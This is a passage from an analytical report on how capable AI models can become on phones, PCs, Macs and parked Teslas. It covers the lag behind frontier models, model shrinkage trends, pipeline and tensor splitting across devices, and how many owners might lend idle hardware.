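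The extra hardware may improve capability less than its price suggests. GLM-5.2 scored one point higher on the August index than a model with 1/28 as many parameters. On single questions, increasing the parameters from 32 billion to 120 billion had an equally small effect.

Phones depend on much heavier compression. PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (2026) describes two compressed versions of an earlier 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, which takes 18 GB at 4 bits per weight. One version limits each weight to −1, 0 or +1 and takes 5.9 GB. The other uses only −1 and +1 and takes 3.9 GB, small enough for an iPhone 17 Pro. A phone with 55 GB per second of memory bandwidth could write at most 14 tokens per second with the smaller version (own arithmetic).

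If these files keep most of the original's ability, they are far better than anything Dong and Jiang tested. PrismML presents the 5.9 GB version as the one for quality, which implies that the 3.9 GB phone version is of lower quality. In November, PrismML announced a version based on Qwen3.8 27B, still at 5.9 GB, in *Introducing Ternary Bonsai 2.5 27B*. The company calls it by far the strongest model of its size for agent work. A useful independent test would compare the 3.9 GB file with an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, which takes the same memory.

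### How far they trail the frontier

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models small enough to fit on one top gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch compared them on four benchmarks. GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro consist of difficult exam questions, the Artificial Analysis index combines several tests, and LMArena ranks models by people's votes on their replies.

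The next table illustrates the method with pairs of models from Epoch's data. The pairing and the gaps are this report's own.

| Benchmark | Best model that fit the card | Earlier frontier model with a similar score | Gap | GPT-5, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | EXAONE 4.0 32B, July 2025: 74 | o1, December 2024: 75 | 7 months | 85 |
| MMLU-Pro | EXAONE 4.0 32B, July 2025: 82 | o1, December 2024: 84 | 7 months | 87 |
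| Artificial Analysis index | Qwen3 30B-A3B, July 2025: 53 | o1, December 2024: 52 | 8 months | 69 |
| LMArena | Qwen3 30B-A3B, July 2025: 1,382 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024: 1,367 | 9 months | 1,461 |

Epoch warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models to specific benchmarks, so the real lag may be somewhat longer. *How far behind are open models?* offers evidence of such tuning. It compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks and found that open models trailed by 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but by 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Adding the same four months to Epoch's estimate would give a lag of 10 to 16 months for gaming cards (own arithmetic), or longer if small models are tuned more heavily than large ones.

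A 32-billion-parameter model fits on a card with 32 GB of memory only after it is compressed by quantization. Developers usually publish scores for the uncompressed model, so those scores slightly overstate the capability of the version that fits.

By the estimate given earlier, only about 45 million devices could hold a 32-billion-parameter model and its cache for a long task. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) describes models that run on a personal computer as accessible to billions of people, which is true of much smaller models but not of models this size.

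Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which lists its work through October 2026, includes no newer measurement for consumer hardware. The August 2026 score of Qwen3.8 27B is weak evidence that the lag has not grown. If that model really is close to GLM-5.2, the best model that fits on a gaming card now trails the frontier by little more than GLM-5.2 does.

Epoch AI's better-known figure of four months covers open-weight models of any size. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the most capable of these have trailed the best closed models by about four months since January 2026, slightly more than in October 2025. The lag is measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The average gap was 8 points, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Most of the models behind this figure need hundreds of gigabytes of memory, so it barely applies to phones and laptops.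 Epoch estimates that even the largest open-weight models lag by 6 to 7 months in cybersecurity and about 7 months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly.

### Will models keep shrinking?

A fixed lag means gaming cards will soon run models as capable as today's best. Some people expect much smaller devices to follow. In *Mythos-class models will diffuse throughout the world by 2029*, Saagar Pateder forecasts that a model as capable as Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, will fit in 16 GB of memory by early 2029. He also argues that many users would hardly notice the difference between such models. He found Fable 5 little better than its predecessors for his own questions about cooking, fitness and cars.

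The main evidence that models can shrink without losing ability is the "densing law", which Osman used in his talk. Researchers compared 51 open models on five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and found that the best ability per parameter doubled about every three and a half months. If that continues, the number of parameters needed for a given score will keep halving at that rate.

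Osman, whose company helps people run AI on their own hardware, predicted that a model as capable as GLM-5.2 would fit on one RTX 5090 by late 2027. The law gives almost the same date. Osman puts GLM-5.2 at 744 billion parameters, and shrinking that to 27 billion takes 4.8 halvings, or 17 months (own arithmetic). On the Artificial Analysis index, his prediction had nearly come true by August 2026, more than a year early.

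In Epoch's data, Qwen2.5 32B scored 47 on GPQA Diamond and 70 on MMLU-Pro in September 2024. Eight months later, a DeepSeek model a quarter of its size scored 61 and 74, which is about the rate of progress the law predicts. In August 2025, Tencent's Hunyuan 4B, an eighth of Qwen's size, also scored 61 on GPQA Diamond but only 52 on MMLU-Pro, which covers a wider range of subjects. This is only one model, and its maker may have run the two tests differently, but the result is what one would expect if reasoning is easier to fit into fewer weights than facts are.

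A comparison of larger models shows a similar split. According to the write-up of Osman's talk, Qwen3.6 27B beat the older Qwen3.5 397B on some coding tests, but the larger model still did better in several comparisons of knowledge and reasoning. Stored knowledge matters less when a device can look up facts online, but the model still needs enough of it to choose what to search for.

The knowledge a model has to store also limits how far it can shrink. If the densing law held until mid-2029, a model with 8 million parameters would match today's best model with 4 billion (own arithmetic). At 4 bits per parameter, its weights would take up 4 megabytes, about as much as one photo. No file that small could hold what a useful assistant needs to know, so the halving has to slow down at some point, probably first for the models that fit on phones.

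Claims of larger reductions in model size rest on weaker evidence. The investor Tunguz calculates that the number of parameters needed to match GPT-4o on HumanEval, an old test of writing short programs, fell 450-fold in 23 months. Under the law, it would have fallen 95-fold. A 450-fold reduction to 4 billion parameters implies that GPT-4o had 1.8 trillion, a size OpenAI has never confirmed. The 95-fold and 1.8 trillion figures are this report's own arithmetic.

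Prices have fallen more slowly than the densing law might suggest. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year, partly because hardware improved. The law implies that parameter counts alone fall 11-fold a year (own arithmetic). One possible reason is that newer models write more tokens to reach the same score. A data center can supply the extra tokens cheaply, but a phone's owner has to wait for them.

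The small models complete few long tasks, which is a more serious objection, but the models that devices can run have improved here too. Osman recalls that in mid-2025 no local model worked well inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The first that did, GLM 4.5 Air, needed at least four high-end gaming cards, and he says a single card can now run a more capable model. He gives no test results, but his account suggests that small models do become able to do long tasks, only later than large ones.

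Pateder's forecast leaves room for such delays. Early 2029 is about 32 months after Fable 5's release. Epoch's lag of up to 12 months, four months for tuning, and the time for one more halving to get from a 32 GB card to 16 GB add up to less than 20 months (own arithmetic). The densing law leaves less room. Anthropic has not published Fable 5's size, but if the model has 10 trillion parameters, shrinking it to 30 billion would take 29 months under that law. A laptop model therefore looks likely to match Fable 5 in coding and reasoning by early 2029, but a match in broad knowledge looks doubtful.

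None of this would let models on devices catch up with the best models of the day. Interconnects argues that closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, so open models are always catching up. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year on its index since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, the 8-point gap between open and closed models would equal seven months of progress. The gap is four months, so the frontier has probably moved faster in 2026 (own arithmetic). A laptop could run a model as capable as Fable 5 in 2029 and still not meet a standard that moves with the frontier.

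A typical new phone can spare about 4 GB for a model, a quarter of the memory in Pateder's forecast. Halving the memory needed twice more would take seven months at the law's pace, which points to late 2029. But the resulting model would have about 8 billion parameters or fewer, and missing knowledge is likely to matter most at that size.

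## Can many devices together run a model that none of them can hold?

A group of devices can run a model too big for any one of them, but the speed depends heavily on how many devices share the model and how long messages take to travel between them. Four expensive Macs joined by cables can run a model with 816 billion parameters fast enough for interactive work. A chain of phones could hold a model that large, but would take several seconds to generate each token.

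### Two ways to split a model

A language model is a stack of layers. For each token, a layer takes in a list of numbers, changes it and passes a list of the same length to the next layer.

In pipeline splitting, each device stores a few consecutive layers and sends only the list from its last layer to the next device. Berenbaum and Venkatachalam split Llama 3.1 8B this way across Intel laptops in *Pre-Compiled Pipeline Shards for Distributed LLM Inference on Intel AI PC Fleets* (2026). The model's lists have 4,096 numbers, so each transfer between devices, or hop, carried 16 kilobytes (KB) per token. *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues, 2023) gives a figure of about 24 KB for a model with 175 billion parameters. Each device keeps the key-value cache for its own layers, so the cache does not have to move.

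In tensor splitting, each device stores a slice of every layer. The devices work on the same layer at once, then exchange and combine their partial results before continuing. According to *PRISM* (2025), this takes two exchanges per layer. Kimi K2 has 61 layers, so it would need 122 exchanges for every token, even with only two devices.

Tensor splitting also moves more data. Four devices splitting a 61-layer model this way would move the equivalent of 244 lists per token, compared with 3 in a pipeline (own arithmetic, using the formulas in *Jupiter*, 2025). But all the devices read their weights at the same time, so their memory bandwidths add up, whereas in a pipeline only one device at a time works on a given token.

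Even in data centers, the exchanges can take up 30 to 40 percent of decode time when several GPUs share a model, according to *Characterizing Parallelism Strategies in LLM Inference* (2026). On slower networks, they can cancel out the benefit of sharing. *PRISM* cites a test in which six small devices needed a connection of 1,000 megabits per second before tensor splitting beat a single device. For this reason, systems that work over the internet mostly use pipelines.

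### One token across 125 phones

Suppose a model has 500 GB of weights, like Kimi K2.6 at 4 bits, and each phone can spare 4 GB. Holding the weights takes at least 500 ÷ 4 = 125 phones, with no room left over for the key-value cache. If each hop takes 50 milliseconds, the network time for one token is:

125 hops × 0.05 seconds = 6.25 seconds

The phones' own work adds little time. An earlier version of the model, Kimi K2 Thinking, uses 32 billion parameters per token (Geerling, 2025, *1.5 TB of VRAM on Mac Studio*). At 4 bits each, those parameters take up 16 GB, which phones reading 55 GB per second could read in a total of 0.3 seconds for each token. Altogether, a reply of 100 tokens would take more than ten minutes. Writing 100,000 tokens, the least that GPT-5 uses for programming work that takes a human an hour, would take over a week (own arithmetic).

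The example is simplified. A 500 GB model with 61 layers has about 8 GB per layer, which is too much for one of these phones, so two phones would have to share each layer and pass results back and forth. This would still take about 120 hops per token.

An experiment by Borzunov and colleagues supports this way of counting delay. They ran Llama 2 70B on three servers and raised the simulated round-trip delay from under 5 milliseconds to 100 milliseconds, or 50 each way. The speed fell from 2.29 tokens per second to 1.57, so each token took 200 milliseconds longer. That matches four hops of 50 milliseconds, one to each server and one back to the user (own arithmetic).

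The time needed to process a prompt depends more on the network's capacity than on its delay, because the phones can process many tokens together. Kimi K2's lists take up 14 KB each, so an 11,400-token prompt would require sending 163 megabytes over every connection. Volunteers' home connections often run at 20 to 500 megabits per second, according to *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2026). At those speeds the transfer would take 3 to 65 seconds, even with all the connections working at once (own arithmetic).

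### The same model on five desktop computers

Five computers with 128 GB of memory each, such as Nvidia's DGX Spark, could also hold the model. The Spark has a memory bandwidth of 273 GB per second, according to Willison, so five in a pipeline would take 59 milliseconds to read the 16 GB of weights for one token. If each hop on a home network takes 2 milliseconds, the total is 69 milliseconds, or about 14 tokens per second. That is more than 90 times as fast as the phones (own arithmetic).

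With tensor splitting, the computers would read their slices in 12 milliseconds per token, but 122 exchanges of 2 milliseconds each would add 244 milliseconds. The speed would drop to 4 tokens per second. If each exchange took 0.05 milliseconds, the speed would rise to about 55 tokens per second (own arithmetic).

Apple's newer Macs can get close to that delay with remote direct memory access (RDMA), which, as Apple explains, moves data straight from one machine's memory into another's over a Thunderbolt 5 cable. Geerling reports that it cut the delay from 0.3 milliseconds to less than 0.05. This can make a model run much faster. Creative Strategies' *Running a 1T parameter model on a $40K Mac Studio Cluster* gives 5 tokens per second for Kimi K2 over a standard connection and 25 with RDMA.

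### Getting more output from a slow chain

The simplest way to use a pipeline better is to send many requests through it at once, so that different phones work on different requests at the same time. With 125 requests spread along the chain, it would produce a token every 50 milliseconds, or 20 per second in total, but each user would still wait more than 6 seconds per token. The chain could handle more requests, because each phone computes for only about 2 milliseconds per token, but each request needs memory for its own key-value cache. If each of the 125 phones instead ran its own 4-billion-parameter model, together they could generate about 2,200 tokens per second (own arithmetic).

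Borzunov and colleagues ran BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, on ten RTX 3090 gaming cards. A single user got 1.65 tokens per second. When ten people used the cards at once, each got 1.17, so total output rose sevenfold. *Model-Distributed Inference for Large Language Models at the Edge* (2025) applies the same idea to low-power circuit boards, which generate several texts at once to reduce idle time.

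Running more requests at once does not speed up one long task, because each token depends on the ones before it. Summarizing a thousand separate documents could keep every device in a chain busy, but an agent fixing a bug usually has to see the result of one step before it can start the next.

Speculative decoding speeds up a single task because the chain can check several guessed tokens in one trip. If each trip confirmed four tokens, the 125 phones would average 1.6 seconds per token (own arithmetic). Berenbaum and Venkatachalam found that the method made a single laptop 1.33 times as fast on average. In their simulation of a network with 100 milliseconds of delay per hop, their pipeline was fast enough for interactive use only with speculative decoding.

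Chen and colleagues found that the same method, speculative decoding, could reduce total output over the internet. They were serving many requests at once and checking branching sets of guesses, and the extra guesses overloaded slow connections. They added a small filter that discards unlikely guesses before sending the rest. The two results are compatible because speculative decoding needs fewer trips over the network but sends more data on each one.

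Hops take less time between devices that are close together. *Parallax* (Tong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that keeps each copy of a model within one region and splits it among as few devices as possible. But even if all 125 phones were in one building, with 5 milliseconds per hop, they would generate only about one token per second (own arithmetic).

### When a device drops out

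If one device leaves a pipeline, the rest cannot finish the next token without that device's layers. The group also loses its part of the key-value cache. A replacement needs the same weights and has to rebuild the lost part of the cache.

In Petals, a system built by Borzunov and colleagues, the user's device saves everything it sends to each stage of the pipeline. When a server fails, the device sends the saved data to a replacement, which recalculates only its own part of the cache. The researchers tested this method by generating 1,024 tokens with a small version of BLOOM on four GPUs. When one transfer in 1,000 failed, Petals slowed from 10.7 tokens per second to 7.8, while a system that started over after every failure slowed from 15.5 to 0.5. When one in 100 failed, Petals generated 2.2 tokens per second, and the other system did not finish within an hour.

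A chain of 125 phones would need such a repair about every 58 seconds, or once every nine tokens, if the average phone stayed for two hours. Sending a new phone 4 GB of weights at 100 megabits per second would take more than five minutes, so replacements would need to have the weights already. Rebuilding the cache for an 11,400-token text would take at least another 13 seconds for the transfer alone. The user's device would also have to save about 20 GB of data for the 125 stages, more than most phones' memory (own arithmetic).

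The table shows how many spare copies the chain would need if each phone were available 90 percent of the time, independently of the others. All the figures are this report's calculations.

| Phones holding each part | Phones in total | Chance that at least one phone is available for every part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 125 | 0.0002% |
| 2 | 250 | 28% |
| 3 | 375 | 88% |
| 4 | 500 | 99% |

Real phones would probably need more spares, because people in the same region tend to unplug their phones at similar times. The spares can also handle requests, because Parallax can build a separate chain for each request from whichever copies are least busy.

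Groups with fewer devices are much more reliable. A group of five computers, each available 90 percent of the time, would work 59 percent of the time without spares and 95 percent of the time with one spare for each computer (own arithmetic). Quantization also reduces the number of devices needed. Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues calculated in *Petals* (2022) that storing BLOOM in 8 bits instead of 16 would cut the number of 8 GB graphics cards it needed from 44 to 22, which also halves the network delay.

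### Results over the internet

The first version of Petals ran BLOOM on 14 servers in Europe and North America. The servers belonged to individuals and university labs, and most had gaming GPUs. Together they generated 0.83 tokens per second, or 0.79 with a long text. The researchers calculated that a single data-center GPU reading the weights from its computer's main memory could generate at most 0.18 tokens per second. Petals therefore ran a very large model several times faster for people whose own hardware couldn't hold it, but still far too slowly for an agent.

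On newer hardware, the network accounts for a larger share of the delay. Chen and colleagues ran LLaMA-30B through Petals on three RTX 5090 cards in Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania, with 32 requests at a time. Communication over the internet took 58 milliseconds per step, or 57 percent of the total, compared with 10 milliseconds, or 18 percent, in a data center. The internet figures imply about 10 tokens per second for each request (own arithmetic). The team's system, BloomBee, increased total output by up to 1.76 times compared with Petals and Helix, another system. BloomBee is intended for work that can wait, such as processing large sets of documents.

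Tong and colleagues tested Parallax with Qwen3-32B on seven gaming cards in separate data centers, with a network delay of about 10 milliseconds between them. In the best case, Parallax completed 0.40 requests per second, compared with 0.11 for HexGen, an older system. The paper does not give tokens per second. It lists average response times such as 37.6 milliseconds, which cannot be right for a whole reply if the model's layers are split across data centers with a 10-millisecond delay between them and each reply has many tokens. The correct unit may be seconds.

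The models in these newer tests, LLaMA-30B and Qwen3-32B, would each fit on a single RTX 5090 at 4 bits, so neither test needed several cards for memory alone. The tests are good evidence about network delays, but they do not show that home computers can run a trillion-parameter model at a useful speed over the internet.

### Results on local networks

Local groups have run much larger models. Geerling used exo, an open-source program that supports RDMA, to run models on four Mac Studios borrowed from Apple. The four have 1.5 TB of memory between them and cost just under $40,000 in total. The table below gives the speeds from his tests, as listed by AppleInsider, along with those from Apple's *Local and Distributed Large LLM Inference with MLX and RDMA* (2026) and from the Intel laptops.

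| Model | Hardware | Software | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1, 671 billion parameters | One Mac Studio | exo | 21.1 |
| Same model | Two Mac Studios | exo | 27.8 |
| Same model | Four Mac Studios | exo | 32.5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, 1 trillion | Two Mac Studios | llama.cpp | 18.5 |
| Same model | Two Mac Studios | exo | 21.6 |
| Same model | Four Mac Studios | exo | 28.3 |
| Muse Spark Open, 816 billion | Four newer Mac Studios | Apple's MLX | More than 36 |
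| Llama 3.1 8B | Two Intel laptops on Wi-Fi | Berenbaum and Venkatachalam's | 44 for two users |

Kimi K2 Thinking takes up more than 600 GB, so no single Mac could have held it. Grouping the Macs made it possible to run a new instance of the model, and it ran fast.

Splitting a model across several machines is usually a poor way to increase total output if it already fits on one. Four Macs ran DeepSeek only 1.5 times as fast as one. Two of the four had 512 GB of memory, enough for each to hold its own copy. Working on separate tasks, those two would have written a total of 42 tokens per second, compared with 27.8 when they shared one copy. Muse Spark Open reads about 25 GB of weights per token, so four Macs that each read 1.2 TB per second could in theory write 190 tokens per second. They reached about a fifth of that (own arithmetic).

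The trade-off was similar on the laptops. Each of the two users got about 22 tokens per second, slightly less than the 24.5 that one laptop produced when running the whole model alone. Berenbaum and Venkatachalam also ran a 70-billion-parameter model, too large for any one of their machines, on four Intel PCs in a cloud facility. They describe its speed as interactive.

Larger groups of Macs are hard to build. Geerling notes that there are no Thunderbolt 5 switches, so every Mac needs a cable to every other Mac, and in late 2025 the limit was four Macs. He was using prerelease software and sometimes had to restart the whole group.

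### Where pooling adds capable instances

Pooling makes it possible to run more copies of capable models when a few machines with a lot of memory sit next to each other. Two to four Mac Studios can run some of the strongest open-weight models at 20 to 36 tokens per second, about the speed that Epoch AI assumes users expect. Such groups will remain rare while they cost tens of thousands of dollars, though Voorhees (2026), in *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, an Over 800 Billion Parameter Model*, describes the hardware as within enterprise budgets today.

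Ordinary office PCs could form many more groups, though with smaller models. By the earlier estimate, about 97 million PCs with NPUs have too little memory to run a 32-billion-parameter model on a long task. In groups of three, they could hold up to 32 million copies, while 45 million devices can each hold one alone. A standard model of that size would write only about 5 tokens per second. A mixture-of-experts model that uses 3 billion parameters per token could reach about 30, assuming 5 milliseconds per hop (own arithmetic). The real number of groups would be far smaller, because few homes have three such PCs and office machines are often busy at the same time.

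Pooled phones can run only slow copies of the model. If all 1.5 billion fast phones joined chains of 500, including spares, they would form 3 million chains, each running one copy. Each chain could process a large batch of documents overnight, but on a single task it would write about one fiftieth as fast as a person thinks (own arithmetic).

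## Would owners' idle devices be available?

The totals so far assume that every device runs a model at full speed all day. How much of that capacity is available for AI depends on who would use it. Owners may run models for themselves or lend their devices to a network that serves other people. Intruders may also use the devices without permission.

### Owners who run models for themselves

Owners don't need persuading to run a model for their own use, but the amount of work they have for it limits how much they use their devices. In tests by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, an iPhone took 37 seconds to answer a query. Someone who asked 20 questions a day would keep the phone busy for about 12 minutes, or 0.9 percent of the time (own arithmetic).

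Agents that work in the background could use far more of a device's time. An agent that sorts files or tests changes to a program overnight might run for eight hours. Desktop computers suit this work best because they have mains power and fans. A laptop usually goes to sleep when its owner closes the lid.

Owners can also send the same work to a data center, which has better models and doesn't drain their battery. Many will do so unless they care about privacy, have no connection or want to avoid a subscription.

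### Elon Musk's fleet of parked Teslas

The best-known plan for lending devices comes from Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive. In October 2025 he told investors that Teslas could run AI models for other people when nobody was driving them. He imagined 100 million cars with a kilowatt of computing hardware each, or 100 gigawatts (GW) in total, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says idling Tesla cars could create massive 100-million-vehicle strong computer*. He had made the same pitch on an earlier earnings call, and Hawkins, in *Elon Musk wants to turn Tesla's fleet into AWS for AI*, compared the pitch to a late-night dorm-room idea.

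Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold through 2025 would need about 30 GW at full load, roughly the peak demand of New York State. The estimate includes a 2.5-fold allowance for cooling, networking and other equipment, so the chips alone would need about 12 GW (own arithmetic). Musk counted only the cars' computers and pointed out that the cars already have cooling and power conversion. The fairer comparison is therefore with 12 GW, and his fleet would have more than eight times that.

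**Number of cars.** Tesla had delivered just over 10 million cars by the third quarter of 2026 (苏, *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*, 2026), and perhaps 9.5 million are still on the road (assumed). The earlier total used Jarich's figure of 5 million for the end of 2024, which looks too low because Tesla's *Q1 2026 Update* (2026) shows 7.6 million deliveries by March 2025. Using 9.5 million instead would add only about 0.3 million H100-equivalents to the 25 million for all devices (own arithmetic).

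A fleet of 100 million Teslas is a long way off. Tesla delivered 486,532 cars in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of slightly under 2 million a year (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla (TSLA) releases Q3 2026 financial results*). Musk said in 2025 that production could reach 3 million a year within 24 months. If a car lasts 20 years, that rate would support a fleet of 60 million at most. A fleet of 100 million would require 5 million cars a year for 20 years (own arithmetic).

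About half the cars, or 5 million, probably have AI4, the computer that Tesla introduced in 2023. Most of the rest have the 2019 computer or its predecessors. Musk said in April 2026 that the 2019 computer has only an eighth of AI4's memory bandwidth (Alvarez 2026, *FULL TRANSCRIPT*).

According to Musk, Tesla's AI4 computer has two chips with 16 GB of memory each. At 4 bits, the weights of a 32-billion-parameter model would fill one chip, leaving no room for the cache. Musk expects an upgraded version with 32 GB per chip in mid-2027, which could hold such a model and the cache for a long task. The earlier estimate that no parked Tesla could do this was based on the 2019 computer, so it will not apply to cars with the upgraded version.

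AI4 probably draws about 150 watts (assumed), far less than a kilowatt. Figures for its successor, AI5, conflict. *Tesla Vehicles to Become Mobile Compute Nodes* (2026), by Basenor, which sells Tesla accessories, lists AI5 at under 50 watts, while Musk gave a figure of up to 800 watts in 2024.

AI5's memory would matter more than its computing power. Basenor lists it with nine times AI4's memory and about eight times its computing power. AI4 has 16 GB, so AI5 would have 144 GB, enough for a model with 200 billion parameters at 4 bits (own arithmetic). Nerra Network's *Tesla finalizes AI 5, revives Dojo 3* (2026), an enthusiasts' newsletter, reports that Musk considers the chip equal to Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100. If he is right, a million cars with the chip would add about a million H100-equivalents. But Musk said in April that AI5 would go into robots and data centers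 first, because cars didn't need it yet.

Most cars are parked about 95 percent of the time, but few are plugged in for that long. An owner who charges at home for 11 hours, three nights a week, keeps the car plugged in 20 percent of the time (own arithmetic). Many owners have no charger at home.

EVXL's *Tesla's Parked Fleet as Global AI Network* (2025) lists limited bandwidth as a possible obstacle. This is a serious problem if one model has to be split across many cars, because of the network delays described earlier. A car that runs a whole model by itself needs to receive very little data for each prompt, since even 11,400 tokens is only about 50 kilobytes of text. It could download the model's weights over home Wi-Fi.

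Some jobs need more data. An agent watching a computer screen as live video at 5 megabits per second would use about 2 GB an hour (own arithmetic). Coverage is also a problem. Musk complained in July that he loses his phone signal on the way to work in Silicon Valley. He plans to put Starlink satellite internet in all Teslas in countries where Starlink operates, and expects it to make data much cheaper, according to Sina Finance's *Full text* (2026).

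**Battery wear.** Drawing a kilowatt for 23 hours a day would use 23 kilowatt-hours, more than twice what a typical car uses to drive 60 kilometers. If all of that passed through the battery, the battery would wear out much sooner. AI4 would use less. If the computer draws 150 watts and keeping the rest of the car awake takes another 150, ten hours in an office car park would use 3 kilowatt-hours, or about 20 kilometers of range (own arithmetic). Running the work only while the car is plugged in would avoid most of the wear.

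PC Gamer's *Elon Musk suggested a novel use for 'bored' Tesla cars* doubts that owners would use their electricity and wear out their cars' chips to benefit Musk's other companies, and suggests sharing the profits. The profits would be small. Basenor puts Tesla's AI4 computer at 100 to 150 TOPS, at most about a thirteenth of an H100. If an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour (assumed), a proportional price for an AI4 is 19 cents an hour, of which electricity would take about 5 cents. Over the 1,750 hours a year that the car is plugged in, that leaves about $250 for the owner and Tesla to share (own arithmetic). Customers would probably want a discount because a car could drive away mid-job.

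The next table puts these factors together. The 10 percent for owners who take part is an assumption, discussed further below.

| | Musk's proposal | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cars with a suitable computer | 100 million | 5 million |
| Power of each computer | 1,000 watts | 150 watts |
| Total if all of them run | 100 GW | 0.75 GW |
| Total if only plugged-in cars run (20 percent) | | 0.15 GW |
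| Total if 10 percent of owners take part | | 0.015 GW |

The last figure is about 0.1 percent of the 12 GW for data-center chips. Even if every owner agreed, the plugged-in cars would reach only about 1 percent. Cars also do less computing per watt. AI4 performs about one trillion operations per second per watt, compared with nearly three trillion for an H100 (own arithmetic).

### What Tesla did in 2026

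According to Basenor, Tesla posted in March that its cars would become "mobile compute nodes" but had not explained how owners would be paid or how their privacy would be affected.

Two days earlier, Musk had announced Digital Optimus, an agent that operates a computer by watching its screen. Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says 'Digital Optimus' Works On All Tesla Cars* explains that a small model on Tesla's hardware uses the last five seconds of video to control the mouse and keyboard, while Grok, a large model from Musk's company xAI, directs it. Basenor's *Tesla & xAI's Digital Optimus* (2026) reported that the agent would launch in about six months and run on any car with Tesla's AI4 computer. If the agent works only for the car's owner, it avoids most of the problems with pay and consent. It would still depend on a data center for the harder reasoning.

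By July, Musk was promoting a different use of the same computers to investors. Tesla would fill large boxes called "Megapods" with AI4 computers and place them at its Supercharger stations, according to a transcript from AllMind (2026). He estimated that the stations have about 7 GW of power, more than nine times what all the AI4 cars could draw. Megapods would stay in place, could run all day and wouldn't need an owner's permission. But they would count as small data centers, so they wouldn't add to the capacity of consumer devices.

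Tesla could use the robotaxis it owns as it likes, but these cars have the least idle time, since Tesla says they run almost continuously. There were also only about 2,250 Cybercabs, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi, by late August, according to Nerra Network.

Tesla's first-quarter update lists two training clusters with a combined capacity of more than 230,000 H100-equivalents. The 5 million AI4 cars together have at most about 380,000. If 10 percent of owners took part and 20 percent of their cars were plugged in at any moment, only about 7,600 would be available (own arithmetic). That is about 3 percent of the clusters' capacity, so Tesla could add more by slightly expanding a data center.

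### How many people lend their computers

Folding@home, which simulates proteins for medical research, is the best precedent for a network of volunteers. It had about 30,000 active devices before the Covid-19 pandemic. The number passed one million in spring 2020, when the project turned to the coronavirus, according to Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues (2021) in *SARS-CoV-2 simulations go exascale*. About 280,000 graphics cards were running when the researchers measured the network's speed. So many people joined that the project's servers could not hand out work fast enough to keep every volunteer's machine busy.

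Most of the surge was gone within about a year, and the number of active devices later fell back to tens of thousands, according to the project's public statistics. Even at the peak, with a famous cause and millions of people stuck at home, the project ran on no more than about 0.1 percent of the world's PCs (own calculation).

Making it easy to join helps, but only a small share of those who join may be available at any one time. Sony built Folding@home into the PlayStation 3 and said in 2012 that more than 15 million owners had taken part, about a fifth of the consoles sold. Only tens of thousands were running it at any one time. Tesla could likewise add a button to every car's screen, but many owners might try it once and not take part again.

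Paying owners hasn't attracted many more people so far. Salad, a Utah company that pays people for the use of their graphics cards, lists more than 60,000 daily active cards, according to Tom's Hardware's *Startups want to rent your idle gaming PC for AI tasks*. That is 0.06 percent of the world's 100 million gaming cards, and some of them may be without a customer for much of the day.

Two newer companies, Far Labs in Abu Dhabi and Evolving Edge in Texas, are building similar markets for AI inference, aimed at small open-weight models. To protect the owners, they isolate customers' work from the rest of the PC and encrypt the traffic. Customers worry that the stranger who owns the machine might be able to read their data.

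The hourly pay is almost certainly well below the minimum wage, though Tom's Hardware describes it as close. The US federal minimum is $7.25 an hour, and a whole H100 rents for much less than that. A gaming card that draws 400 watts also uses about 7 cents of electricity an hour at 17 cents per kilowatt-hour (own arithmetic). The owner may lose money in countries with expensive power, or in summer when the room needs cooling.

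Participation could rise if computing power became scarcer and rental prices went up. The 60,000 cards are therefore better evidence of how many a network can attract at present prices than of the most it could ever attract.

### Limits on phones

Apple and Google decide what apps may do while a phone's owner isn't looking at them, and their rules leave little room for lending.

An iPhone normally suspends an app soon after it leaves the screen. Apps can request longer background sessions, but iOS schedules them, usually while the phone is idle and charging, and stops them when the owner picks up the phone. Since 2025, apps have also been able to finish a long job the owner started, as long as they show its progress and let the owner cancel it. Apple's App Store rules forbid apps from running unrelated background processes, such as cryptocurrency mining. Running a stranger's AI requests would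 probably break this rule.

Android's limits on background work are somewhat looser. When a phone is unplugged and motionless with its screen off, the system postpones most background work and network access. An app that needs to keep working must show a notification, and recent versions limit some kinds of long-running work to six hours a day. Google's store bans apps that mine cryptocurrency on the phone. When Google opened its built-in model, Gemini Nano, to developers in 2025, it let apps use the model only while they were on the screen. Many phone makers add stricter battery rules.

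These limits are justified, since a phone running a model at full speed can become too hot to hold within two minutes. But they mostly restrict outside developers. Apple and Google could use a software update to let their own assistants work overnight on more than a billion phones while the phones charge. Whether idle phones become available therefore depends more on these two companies than on owners' willingness to install an app.

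PCs and Macs have no comparable restrictions. Their owners can run what they like for as long as the machine stays awake.

### Use without permission

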